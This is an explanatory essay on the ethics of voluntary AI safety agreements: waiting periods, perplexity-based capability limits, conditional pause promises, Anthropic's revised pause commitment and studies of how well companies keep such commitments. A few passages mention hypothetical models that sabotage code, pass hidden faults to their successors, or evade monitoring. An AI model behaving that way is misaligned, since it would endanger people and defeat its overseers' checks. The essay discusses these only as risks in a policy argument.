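The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas described two ways in which human laws come from basic moral principles. Some laws are conclusions drawn from a principle, such as the rule against killing, which follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others fill in a detail that the principle leaves open. For example, Aquinas thought wrongdoers deserve punishment, but that reason alone does not fix the penalty. He compared the lawmaker to a craftsman who knows he has to build a house and must still decide on its shape.

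Agreements among AI developers contain some rules that follow from an existing duty and others that fill in details the duty leaves open. The rule that a developer must look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model follows from the duty not to endanger people. The White House accord's provision for a board committee fills in a detail.

People who need to act together often have several good plans to choose from, and debate may never settle which is best. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis argued that only unanimous agreement or a decision by someone with authority can settle the choice. A compact relies on agreement, so it can settle the choice only among those who join.

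Sometimes people settle on one plan without discussing it at all. In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis analysed cases such as driving on one side of the road. Roughly, a regular way of behaving is a convention on his account when these conditions hold, and everyone knows that they do:

1. Almost everyone behaves that way.
2. Almost everyone expects the others to do so.
3. Each person prefers to do so as long as the others do.
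4. Some other regularity would have served about as well, and people would have preferred to follow that one if the others had.

Drivers have a duty not to endanger people, even if they never promised anyone anything. The convention about which side of the road to use only determines which side is dangerous, so driving on the left violates that duty in France but not in Britain.

Few questions in AI safety are as simple as which side of the road to drive on. Unlike a driver who is alone on the wrong side, a developer may gain a lot by being the only one to skip a delay.

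### The wait before a model helps to build its successor

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei announced this in a November 2026 essay, but recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. His outline for legislation includes similar speed limits to slow recursive self-improvement, which could otherwise advance faster than people can supervise it.

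The length of the wait would matter most if models could be built quickly. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next, and building eventually takes almost no time. A 14-day wait would then allow about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. While a new generation takes many months to build, a 14-day wait makes little difference.

A developer has a duty to wait before putting a model to work, even if developers haven't agreed on how long. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor, where the fault might be harder to find, so reasonable care requires the developer to check the model first. Suppose the necessary checks take ten days. The duty sets only a minimum delay, so a developer that puts the model to work on day 1 is careless, but one that starts on day 20 or day 40 is not.

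Suppose the leading developers agree to wait 60 days. A developer that starts on day 40 does wrong, although its model is no more dangerous than it would have been without the agreement. It has broken its word and taken a 20-day advantage over competitors that are still waiting.

Waiting 59 days would probably have been just as safe as waiting 60, but 58 would also have been about as safe as 59, and a developer that reasons this way each time will end up not waiting at all. The companies needed a fixed number because each would be tempted to decide that its own model was ready. Outsiders can also count days much more easily than they can judge whether a company has been careful. These are reasons to keep to 60 days even if 75 would have worked equally well.

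Developers could not justify agreeing on three days if the checks take ten, since they cannot reduce what they owe outsiders by agreeing among themselves. Even a generous number of days does not replace the checks. A developer that discovers on day 59 that its model has been sabotaging code cannot put it to work two days later just because the agreed period has ended.

Anthropic chose its 14-day delay alone, so the number binds no other company, and Amodei said that Anthropic may raise it. A critic could argue that Amodei himself has said how long a careful delay would be, and that Anthropic's is much shorter. According to The Straits Times, he holds that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his remark that American developers are rarely more than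 a few months apart, so he could add that a long wait is too much to ask of one company. The first answer is adequate only if Anthropic can find serious faults within two weeks, and the second makes Anthropic's duty depend on what its rivals do.

An agreement that sets a wait in days must also define its terms. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes the wait as starting after training, but developers often keep training a model after they have begun to use it. The agreement would therefore have to establish when training ends and how much retraining makes a model new. It would also have to define what counts as helping. Most people would count a model that designs the next training method, but they might disagree about one that only corrects errors in the code.

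### How to measure a limit on capability

Amodei also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits. Both plans require a way to measure a model's capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

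Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting the next word, so a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

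Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to pass an agreed limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and would make passing the first threshold depend mainly on how well people can monitor the models. But PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, so developers that accepted his proposal as it stands would have agreed on a scale but not on a limit.

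Choosing a common scale is the part of this problem most like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because the choice of unit matters much less than having everyone use the same one. Developers split text into tokens in different ways and test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models, using OpenAI's test texts and the same way of splitting them. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he suggested that laboratories might later measure their results per byte of text, which would avoid the problem of different tokens.

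A more serious question is whether perplexity measures the right thing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

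A limit on perplexity would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* when summarising Anthropic's reply. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite. It would look very weak by this measure but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

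Pachocki had conceded part of this himself. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four weaknesses he acknowledged, including that the measure ignores advances made after pretraining. Kaplan would combine an index of what the finished model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

This dispute differs from the one about the waiting period, where either 60 or 75 days will do because both give a developer time to check its model. A measure that lets the more capable model through may not serve the limit's purpose at all, even if developers agree on it. Larsen and colleagues would nevertheless welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could improve the standard once they had one. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) similarly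 defended early company commitments as rough first versions to try out and revise.

That seems right for a field that changes this fast, provided that the developers agree on how to revise the standard. A company has specified nothing if it may change its own threshold on the day its model reaches it. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards work promised in the White House accord. If the six companies adopted a limit through that work, their least demanding promise would have led to a much more demanding one.

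### When the parties choose a standard that is too weak

Developers know their own strengths when they negotiate. A company whose progress comes mostly from reinforcement learning would lose little from a limit on pretraining, and could sincerely support one without noticing how well it suited the company. All the developers would also benefit from a standard they could all meet easily.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable even though they had followed their trade's usual practice. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. The owners argued that tugs along that coast did not generally carry receivers. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that receivers were cheap and useful, and that "a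 whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices.

Hand accepted that common practice in a trade is usually careful enough, but denied that it defines what care requires. An AI developer that followed an agreed standard could likewise cite this as evidence of care, though the evidence would be weaker if the developers had written the standard to suit themselves. In the same case, a single line of tugs had supplied its crews with receivers, which made it hard for the others to call the precaution impractical. Similarly, if Anthropic's waiting period turns out to catch dangerous faults at little cost, its rivals will find it harder to justify having none.

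Critics have made a similar charge against the White House accord. The newsletter AI Central argues that all six companies already had the four layers of controls, so the accord commits them to nothing new. It also suggests that the companies want these layers to become law because smaller competitors would have to build them from scratch. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

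If AI Central is right about the facts, the accord required no new conduct when the executives signed it. It could still matter later, because a company that previously had audits only by choice may now be obliged to have them. Wheeler's objection is harder to answer. A company that limits its audit to a few harmless questions still has all four layers, but may have learned nothing about whether its models are dangerous. Mowshowitz doubts on thezvi that existing tests and audits have any practical effect, even though the major laboratories already test their models before release.

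In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability. The same should hold for voluntary agreements, whose rules the companies write themselves.

### Whether specifying a duty creates a new one

Suppose again that developers have agreed to wait 60 days and that the necessary checks take ten.

| | Waits 60 days | Starts on day 40 |
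|---|---|---|
| Completes the checks | Keeps the agreement and takes reasonable care | Breaks the agreement but takes reasonable care |
| Skips the checks | Waits as agreed but endangers others | Breaks the agreement and endangers others |

Without the agreement, a developer that completed the checks and started on day 40 would have done nothing wrong, so its duty to wait the last 20 days is new. Aquinas similarly thought that laws that fill in details have only the force of human law. Agreeing on a number makes breaches easier to detect, but it is not enforcement, because it does not itself detect or penalize them.

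But the new duty depends on the old one. The agreement has a point only because an unchecked model might be dangerous, and agreeing on numbers that are too low would breach the old duty. An agreement that specifies a vague duty is therefore best understood as creating a new duty within limits the parties did not choose.

An agreement can occasionally affect what a duty requires even of a developer that has not signed. Suppose that most laboratories agree to report stolen models through one emergency line, staffed day and night, and a developer outside the agreement discovers that its model has been stolen. It already has a duty to warn the people its model endangers. If it emails a general inbox that nobody reads until Monday, it has probably failed in that duty. It never promised to use the emergency line, but the other laboratories' agreement has made that line the best way to reach people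 in time.

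## When one developer's duty depends on what the others do

A developer that waits 60 days before putting a new model to use loses little if its rivals also wait, but loses two months to them if they don't. Companies are therefore reluctant to promise restraint without knowing what the others will do, and some have made their promises depend on it. Such a promise creates a conditional obligation, which applies only if something else is true, such as that the other parties also comply.

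### Three ways to promise a pause

If one developer, Alpha, tells the public "I will pause", the promise binds only Alpha, from the moment Alpha makes it. Another developer, Beta, has promised nothing, so it can carry on without breaking its word, and Alpha must still pause. Beta's conduct does not automatically release Alpha from the promise, though Alpha could ask the public's representatives to do so.

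Some recent announcements resemble this kind of promise. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January, though smaller-scale research continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own standards. None of these steps depends on a rival acting first, though announcing a pause does not always amount to a promise.

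If Alpha instead tells Beta "I will pause if you do", it takes on an obligation immediately but need not pause until Beta does. If Beta makes the same promise, each developer would break its promise only if the other paused and it did not follow. Both could therefore go years without pausing and still keep their promises.

"We will pause" avoids this deadlock, because both developers must stop on the agreed date and neither has to go first.

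| Undertaking | Whom it binds | When the pause is due | If Beta carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will pause" | Alpha | At once, or on a date Alpha names | Alpha must still pause |
| "I will pause if you do" | Alpha | Once Beta pauses | Alpha need not pause, and Beta has broken no promise |
| "We will pause" | Both | On the agreed date | Beta wrongs Alpha, and Alpha may be free to resume |

No compact yet contains a joint promise to pause development. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. It added that companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under verifiable rules (Digi.no's *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause*).

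### Whether an agreement is more than an exchange of promises

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that "we will pause" differs in kind from any set of individual promises. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one of them leaves without a word, the other can object, even if neither promised anything. Gilbert explains that the two have a joint commitment, meaning that they have committed themselves as a body to walking together. People form a joint commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready to be committed together. Because they made it together, no one can withdraw alone, and each owes it to the others to do their part.

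In *Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?* (1993), Gilbert argued that an agreement must be a joint commitment, rather than an exchange of promises as is usually thought. The parties to an ordinary agreement acquire their obligations at the same time, and neither obligation depends on the other party acting first. But if one party defaults, that affects what the other owes. If two developers, Alpha and Beta, simply promise each other to pause, Alpha's promise still stands if Beta breaks its own. If each instead promises to pause if the other does, their obligations are linked, but both remain free to continue.

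Critics such as Kent Bach reply that conditional promises can make each party's duty depend on what the other does. Each developer might promise to pause on 1 March provided that the other has made the same promise and has not gone back on it. Both would then have to pause on 1 March, and either could resume if the other broke its promise. This seems right for a carefully drafted agreement, which can state such conditions in full.

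Gilbert's account is more useful for a loosely worded agreement. The White House accord says that the companies "will meet regularly", which sounds like a group commitment, but its statement that "each of our companies are committed" to controls and audits sounds more like six separate commitments. On that reading, a company could give up its audits without the other five's agreement, though it would still have to answer to the public.

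Gilbert believes that even a coerced or wicked agreement creates a joint commitment. On her view, this commitment concerns what the parties owe one another, which is not always what they ought to do, all things considered. If several companies jointly committed to release dangerous models on the same day and one withdrew, the others might therefore have some standing to complain, but the company that withdrew would still have acted rightly.

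One party's breach frees the others from an agreement only if it defeats the purpose for which they agreed. If Nvidia missed a meeting on standards, it would be absurd for Google to cancel its audits in response. A large developer that secretly trained a new model during a joint pause could defeat the purpose of the pause, while a start-up far behind the frontier probably could not.

### Benefiting from other companies' restraint

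A developer that never joined a compact may still gain from it. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls developed this idea into a duty of fair play and later into his principle of fairness, which he also used to explain promises.

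Suppose five developers pause to repair a fault in a common training method, and a sixth, Gamma, keeps going. Gamma uses the repair tools the five publish and signs up customers who are tired of waiting for the five to resume. Hart's principle suggests that Gamma owes the five something, even though it promised them nothing.

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public-address system. Each of the 365 adults is to run it for a day, playing records and telling stories. One man has enjoyed listening from his window, but when his turn comes he would rather do something else. Nozick thought the man had no duty to give up the day, because otherwise people could impose obligations on others by doing them unrequested favours.

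The philosopher A. John Simmons later distinguished between receiving a benefit and accepting it. Gamma can't avoid living in a world that the pause has made safer, so that benefit alone gives the five no claim against it. But Gamma chose to use their tools and court their customers, knowing that both were available only because the five had stopped. Those choices make the charge of free riding much more convincing against Gamma than against Nozick's listener.

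Gamma could still object. Rawls applied the principle only to just arrangements, so a small company could argue that five giants had designed a pause that suited them. And if the five were secretly still training, Gamma would owe them no restraint in return. Fair play can bind some outsiders in the industry to a compact, but only while its members comply.

### Doing more when others do less

Suppose six developers set up a team to respond to thefts of dangerous models. It costs $60 million a year, so each owes $10 million. If one refuses to pay, the other five could cover the gap by paying $12 million each.

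David Miller argued in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011) that people who have done their fair share have generally done what justice requires. The defaulter still owes the missing $10 million. The others may have humanitarian reasons to help, but nobody can demand the extra $2 million from them in the same way. Anja Karnein disagreed in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). She argued that contributors should settle questions of fairness among themselves, without reducing what people in need receive. On her view, the five should pay the missing money and then pursue the defaulter for it.

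Two adults stand beside a pond in which two children are drowning. One adult walks away. The other pulls out one child and could easily save the second, but goes home because he has done his half. Almost everyone would condemn him, which supports Karnein's position. Miller's position is more attractive when the costs are higher. If four of the six developers refused to pay, the remaining two would owe $30 million each under Karnein's position, and the four that behaved worst would save the most money.

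Neither position allows a developer to do less than its share because others have failed to do theirs. Even on Miller's view, the five must pay their $10 million. A company that wants to relax its standards because its rivals are careless must argue instead that its own contribution is useless or harmful without theirs. That may be true of pausing alone, but it is not true of testing its own model for dangerous faults, which protects people from that model whatever other companies do.

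### A duty to organise

Some dangers are too large for anyone to deal with alone. Suppose several strangers on a beach see a drowning swimmer they can reach only by forming a human chain. Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) that a mere collection of people cannot have a duty as a group, because it has no way of deciding anything. But she argues that each person can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Each stranger on the beach should call out to the others, or respond if someone else calls.

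If a joint slowdown were the only way to keep the risks of AI acceptable, each leading developer would already have a duty to answer serious proposals, to say on what terms it would stop, and to ask governments to remove legal obstacles to an agreement. A company that refused even to talk would be doing wrong even if it had signed nothing. This weakens the case for treating the accord's regular meetings as an entirely new obligation. The companies may already have had a duty to start talking, which the accord made more definite.

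The duty to organise does not require a company to accept whatever terms its rivals offer. It depends on the disputed claim that joint action is necessary, which Anthropic largely accepts. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and says that it "aspires" to promote industry-wide standards through example, research and advocacy. On Collins's argument, a company with those beliefs should regard at least some of this work as a duty.

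### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers severe risks from abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. OpenAI calls an ability High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

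A provision on "marginal risk" covers the possibility that a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of danger, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
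- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but on its own it would do little to prevent one. If OpenAI blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60 percent, OpenAI could drop to 61 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The least careful company would then set the standard for every developer with a similar clause.

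Whether the clause is compatible with the duty not to endanger others therefore depends mostly on its condition about overall risk. If a rival has released a model that anybody can download and that gives full instructions for a weapon, refusing to repeat those instructions may protect hardly anyone. But if the rival's model has few users, dropping that refusal at OpenAI could put the instructions in front of hundreds of millions of people. Reasonable care depends on the facts, including what other companies have done, so the clause can be compatible with the duty. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it would profit from finding that it is.

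OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, wording that commits a company to little. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, apparently before it had finished the rewrite. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only stated an expectation, but readers may have relied on the update coming first.

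### How Anthropic changed its commitment to pause

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in revising what it will do if its rivals are less careful. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy of September 2023, which "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Both versions had exceptions for reckless conduct by others. The first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up AI recklessly. In a footnote to the second, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another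 frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures.

| Version | Position on pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures cannot keep up, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable, with a possible exception if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent measures |
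| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors' progress and safety |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. It promises that in two situations it will delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could replace or greatly speed up top research teams.

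If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

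These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The promise to match safer rivals requires strong evidence about all of them, so it no longer applies if even one company is reckless or secretive. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, which obliges it to think about pausing but not to pause.

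Anthropic added some procedural safeguards. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks its rivals already create, it must explain the argument in a published report, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could neither rule out a serious risk nor prove one. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".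 Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

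### Release, withdrawal or breach

Anthropic's policy change could release it from its commitment only if the people to whom it made the commitment agreed. Its board approved the new policy, but the board acts for Anthropic, which made the promise. No legislature or other representative of the public agreed to the change. The change also could not cancel whatever Anthropic promised in the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop above a risk threshold. Anthropic said in 2024 that its policy helped to satisfy those commitments, and a policy of going ahead because rivals are equally dangerous is hard to reconcile with them.

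A better defence is that Anthropic had kept the right to withdraw. It says it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and the 2024 version described the approach as iterative and referred to future versions, so anyone who read it should have expected changes. Anthropic also announced the rewrite and, by its own account, made it before the old rules required a pause.

The timing is less reassuring than it sounds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a man promises to stop driving if his eyesight fails, then withdraws the promise shortly before an eye test, he has not yet driven against his word, but he has taken away the assurance the promise was meant to give.

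A right to revise also has limits. If it allowed Anthropic to drop any part of the policy for any reason, the "commitment" would have been little more than a description of current plans. A more natural reading is that Anthropic could improve thresholds and tests as knowledge grew. Removing the general promise to pause went well beyond that, and beyond the earlier exceptions for reckless conduct by others. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

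Assurances from a company's staff matter too. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. They had also said he should hold it accountable. This is one person's recollection, and employees cannot always bind their employer in conversation. But if the company knew that its staff were giving such assurances and let them continue, it helped create the expectation it later disappointed.

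It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic had the right to revise the details but broke its word by dropping the central promise, at least to people who had received such assurances. Breaking a promise can be justified, and Anthropic's reasons may be good enough. Competition is the weakest of them, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and even Hobbes allowed people to leave an agreement only over something new. A stronger reason is that governments did not act as Anthropic had hoped. Still, a company that breaks a promise for good reasons owes an explanation and some effort to repair the damage. Anthropic has given the explanation, and its new reports may be part of the repair. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on thezvi, treats the episode as a matter of trust and says the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

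### What remains when a compact collapses

The developers in the earlier example agreed to wait 60 days before deploying a new model, although the necessary checks take only ten. On day 5, Beta announces that it has abandoned the agreement, and the others decide to treat it as over. Alpha no longer has to wait until day 60, because only the agreement required the 50 days beyond the checks. But it must still finish the checks, which it owes to everyone its model might endanger, so it cannot deploy on day 6 just because Beta does.

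International law makes a similar distinction. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one state can allow the others to suspend a treaty, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. For example, a government may not mistreat prisoners of war just because its enemy does, since the prisoners did not break the treaty. Likewise, the people whom a carelessly developed AI model would put at risk are not the ones who broke the developers' agreement.

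Futility can end a duty to contribute to a joint effort that has failed, but it does not generally permit a company to cause the harm itself. A member of a firing squad may not shoot an innocent prisoner just because the other nine will shoot anyway. If Alpha says its pause would be futile because a rival will release something just as dangerous, it would have to show that continuing makes outsiders safer, not just that pausing would achieve nothing.

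Some obligations between the parties survive as well. Alpha must still keep secret any research that Beta shared in confidence, and Beta must still explain why it left. If the companies promised the public that they would have audits, Beta's departure does not release Alpha from its promise. A collapse can also make greater care necessary, because security that was adequate under the agreement may no longer be enough if rivals start trying to steal one another's models.

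## What enforcement adds when developers do not trust one another

Beta announced that it was abandoning the 60-day agreement, but a developer that wanted an advantage might do better to stay in the agreement and quietly start using its model on day 20. Enforcement would give the other parties a dependable way to discover such a breach and a penalty to impose for it. None of the compacts that AI companies have signed provides either.

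### How well companies keep unenforced commitments

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments it obtained in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts its model weights to employees who need them. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

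OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent, but it varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies describe what their models can do |
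| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording is so broad that almost any effort counts |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every kind of risk on the list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
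| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both figures, which differ in whether Palantir gets no points or full marks |

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. High scores can also mislead, because companies would probably have described what their models can do even if they had not signed, since that helps to sell them. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government consortium.

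The scores also don't measure how much signing changed what the companies did. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41 percent. All sixteen had signed much the same text, so the difference must come from something else, such as how much money they had or whether they built frontier models.

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 included a promise to publish a safety framework, and anyone can check whether they kept it. Eight of the twenty signatories had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Those eight broke their promise and faced no penalty.

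Publishing a framework may not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Many of the frameworks say that the company "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, which makes a breach hard to detect. Many also do not make clear who has the final decision on such steps.

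Companies can also change the promise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of such frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Readers who relied on the company's own account of a revision would have missed 30 percent of the important changes and seen only vague descriptions of another 34 percent. Companies were more open about changes that made commitments stricter. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the scheme, reviewed about a third of it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the pattern fits the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

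It is too early to judge the White House accord, because the companies agreed on its first deadlines only when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January to review compliance.

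Deadlines make the accord easier to check, though a company's own directors will do much of the checking. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, judges the accord by the standard American law sets for security agreements on foreign investments, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin's main complaint is that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

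AI commitments are too recent for a long-term comparison of signers with non-signers, but researchers have made that comparison in the chemical industry. American chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution, but faced no explicit penalties for ignoring them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies. They found no sign that joining made companies clean up faster and, if anything, members improved more slowly.

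A likely explanation is that a polluting company could join Responsible Care, benefit from its reputation and change very little. AI companies could do the same under an accord that relies on them to monitor themselves. The comparison is inexact because Responsible Care had many members of very different sizes, while a handful of frontier developers can watch one another more closely.

### A game between two developers

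Distrust can lead even well-meaning developers to break an agreement. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, have agreed to hold back their next models. Each must decide whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything Alpha cares about, including profit and its own safety. Beta's position is the same.

| | Beta holds back | Beta races |
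|---|---|---|
| Alpha holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Alpha races | 3 with a small prize, 5 with a large prize | 2 |

Let p be the chance, in Alpha's view, that Beta holds back. If Alpha holds back too, it can expect 4p. If Alpha races for the small prize, it can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good if 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

With the small prize, both developers prefer joint restraint to any other outcome but might still race. If Alpha thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Beta will keep the agreement, Alpha's expected payoff is 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back. Beta may reason the same way about Alpha. If so, both race and each gets 2 instead of 4, even though neither is greedy.

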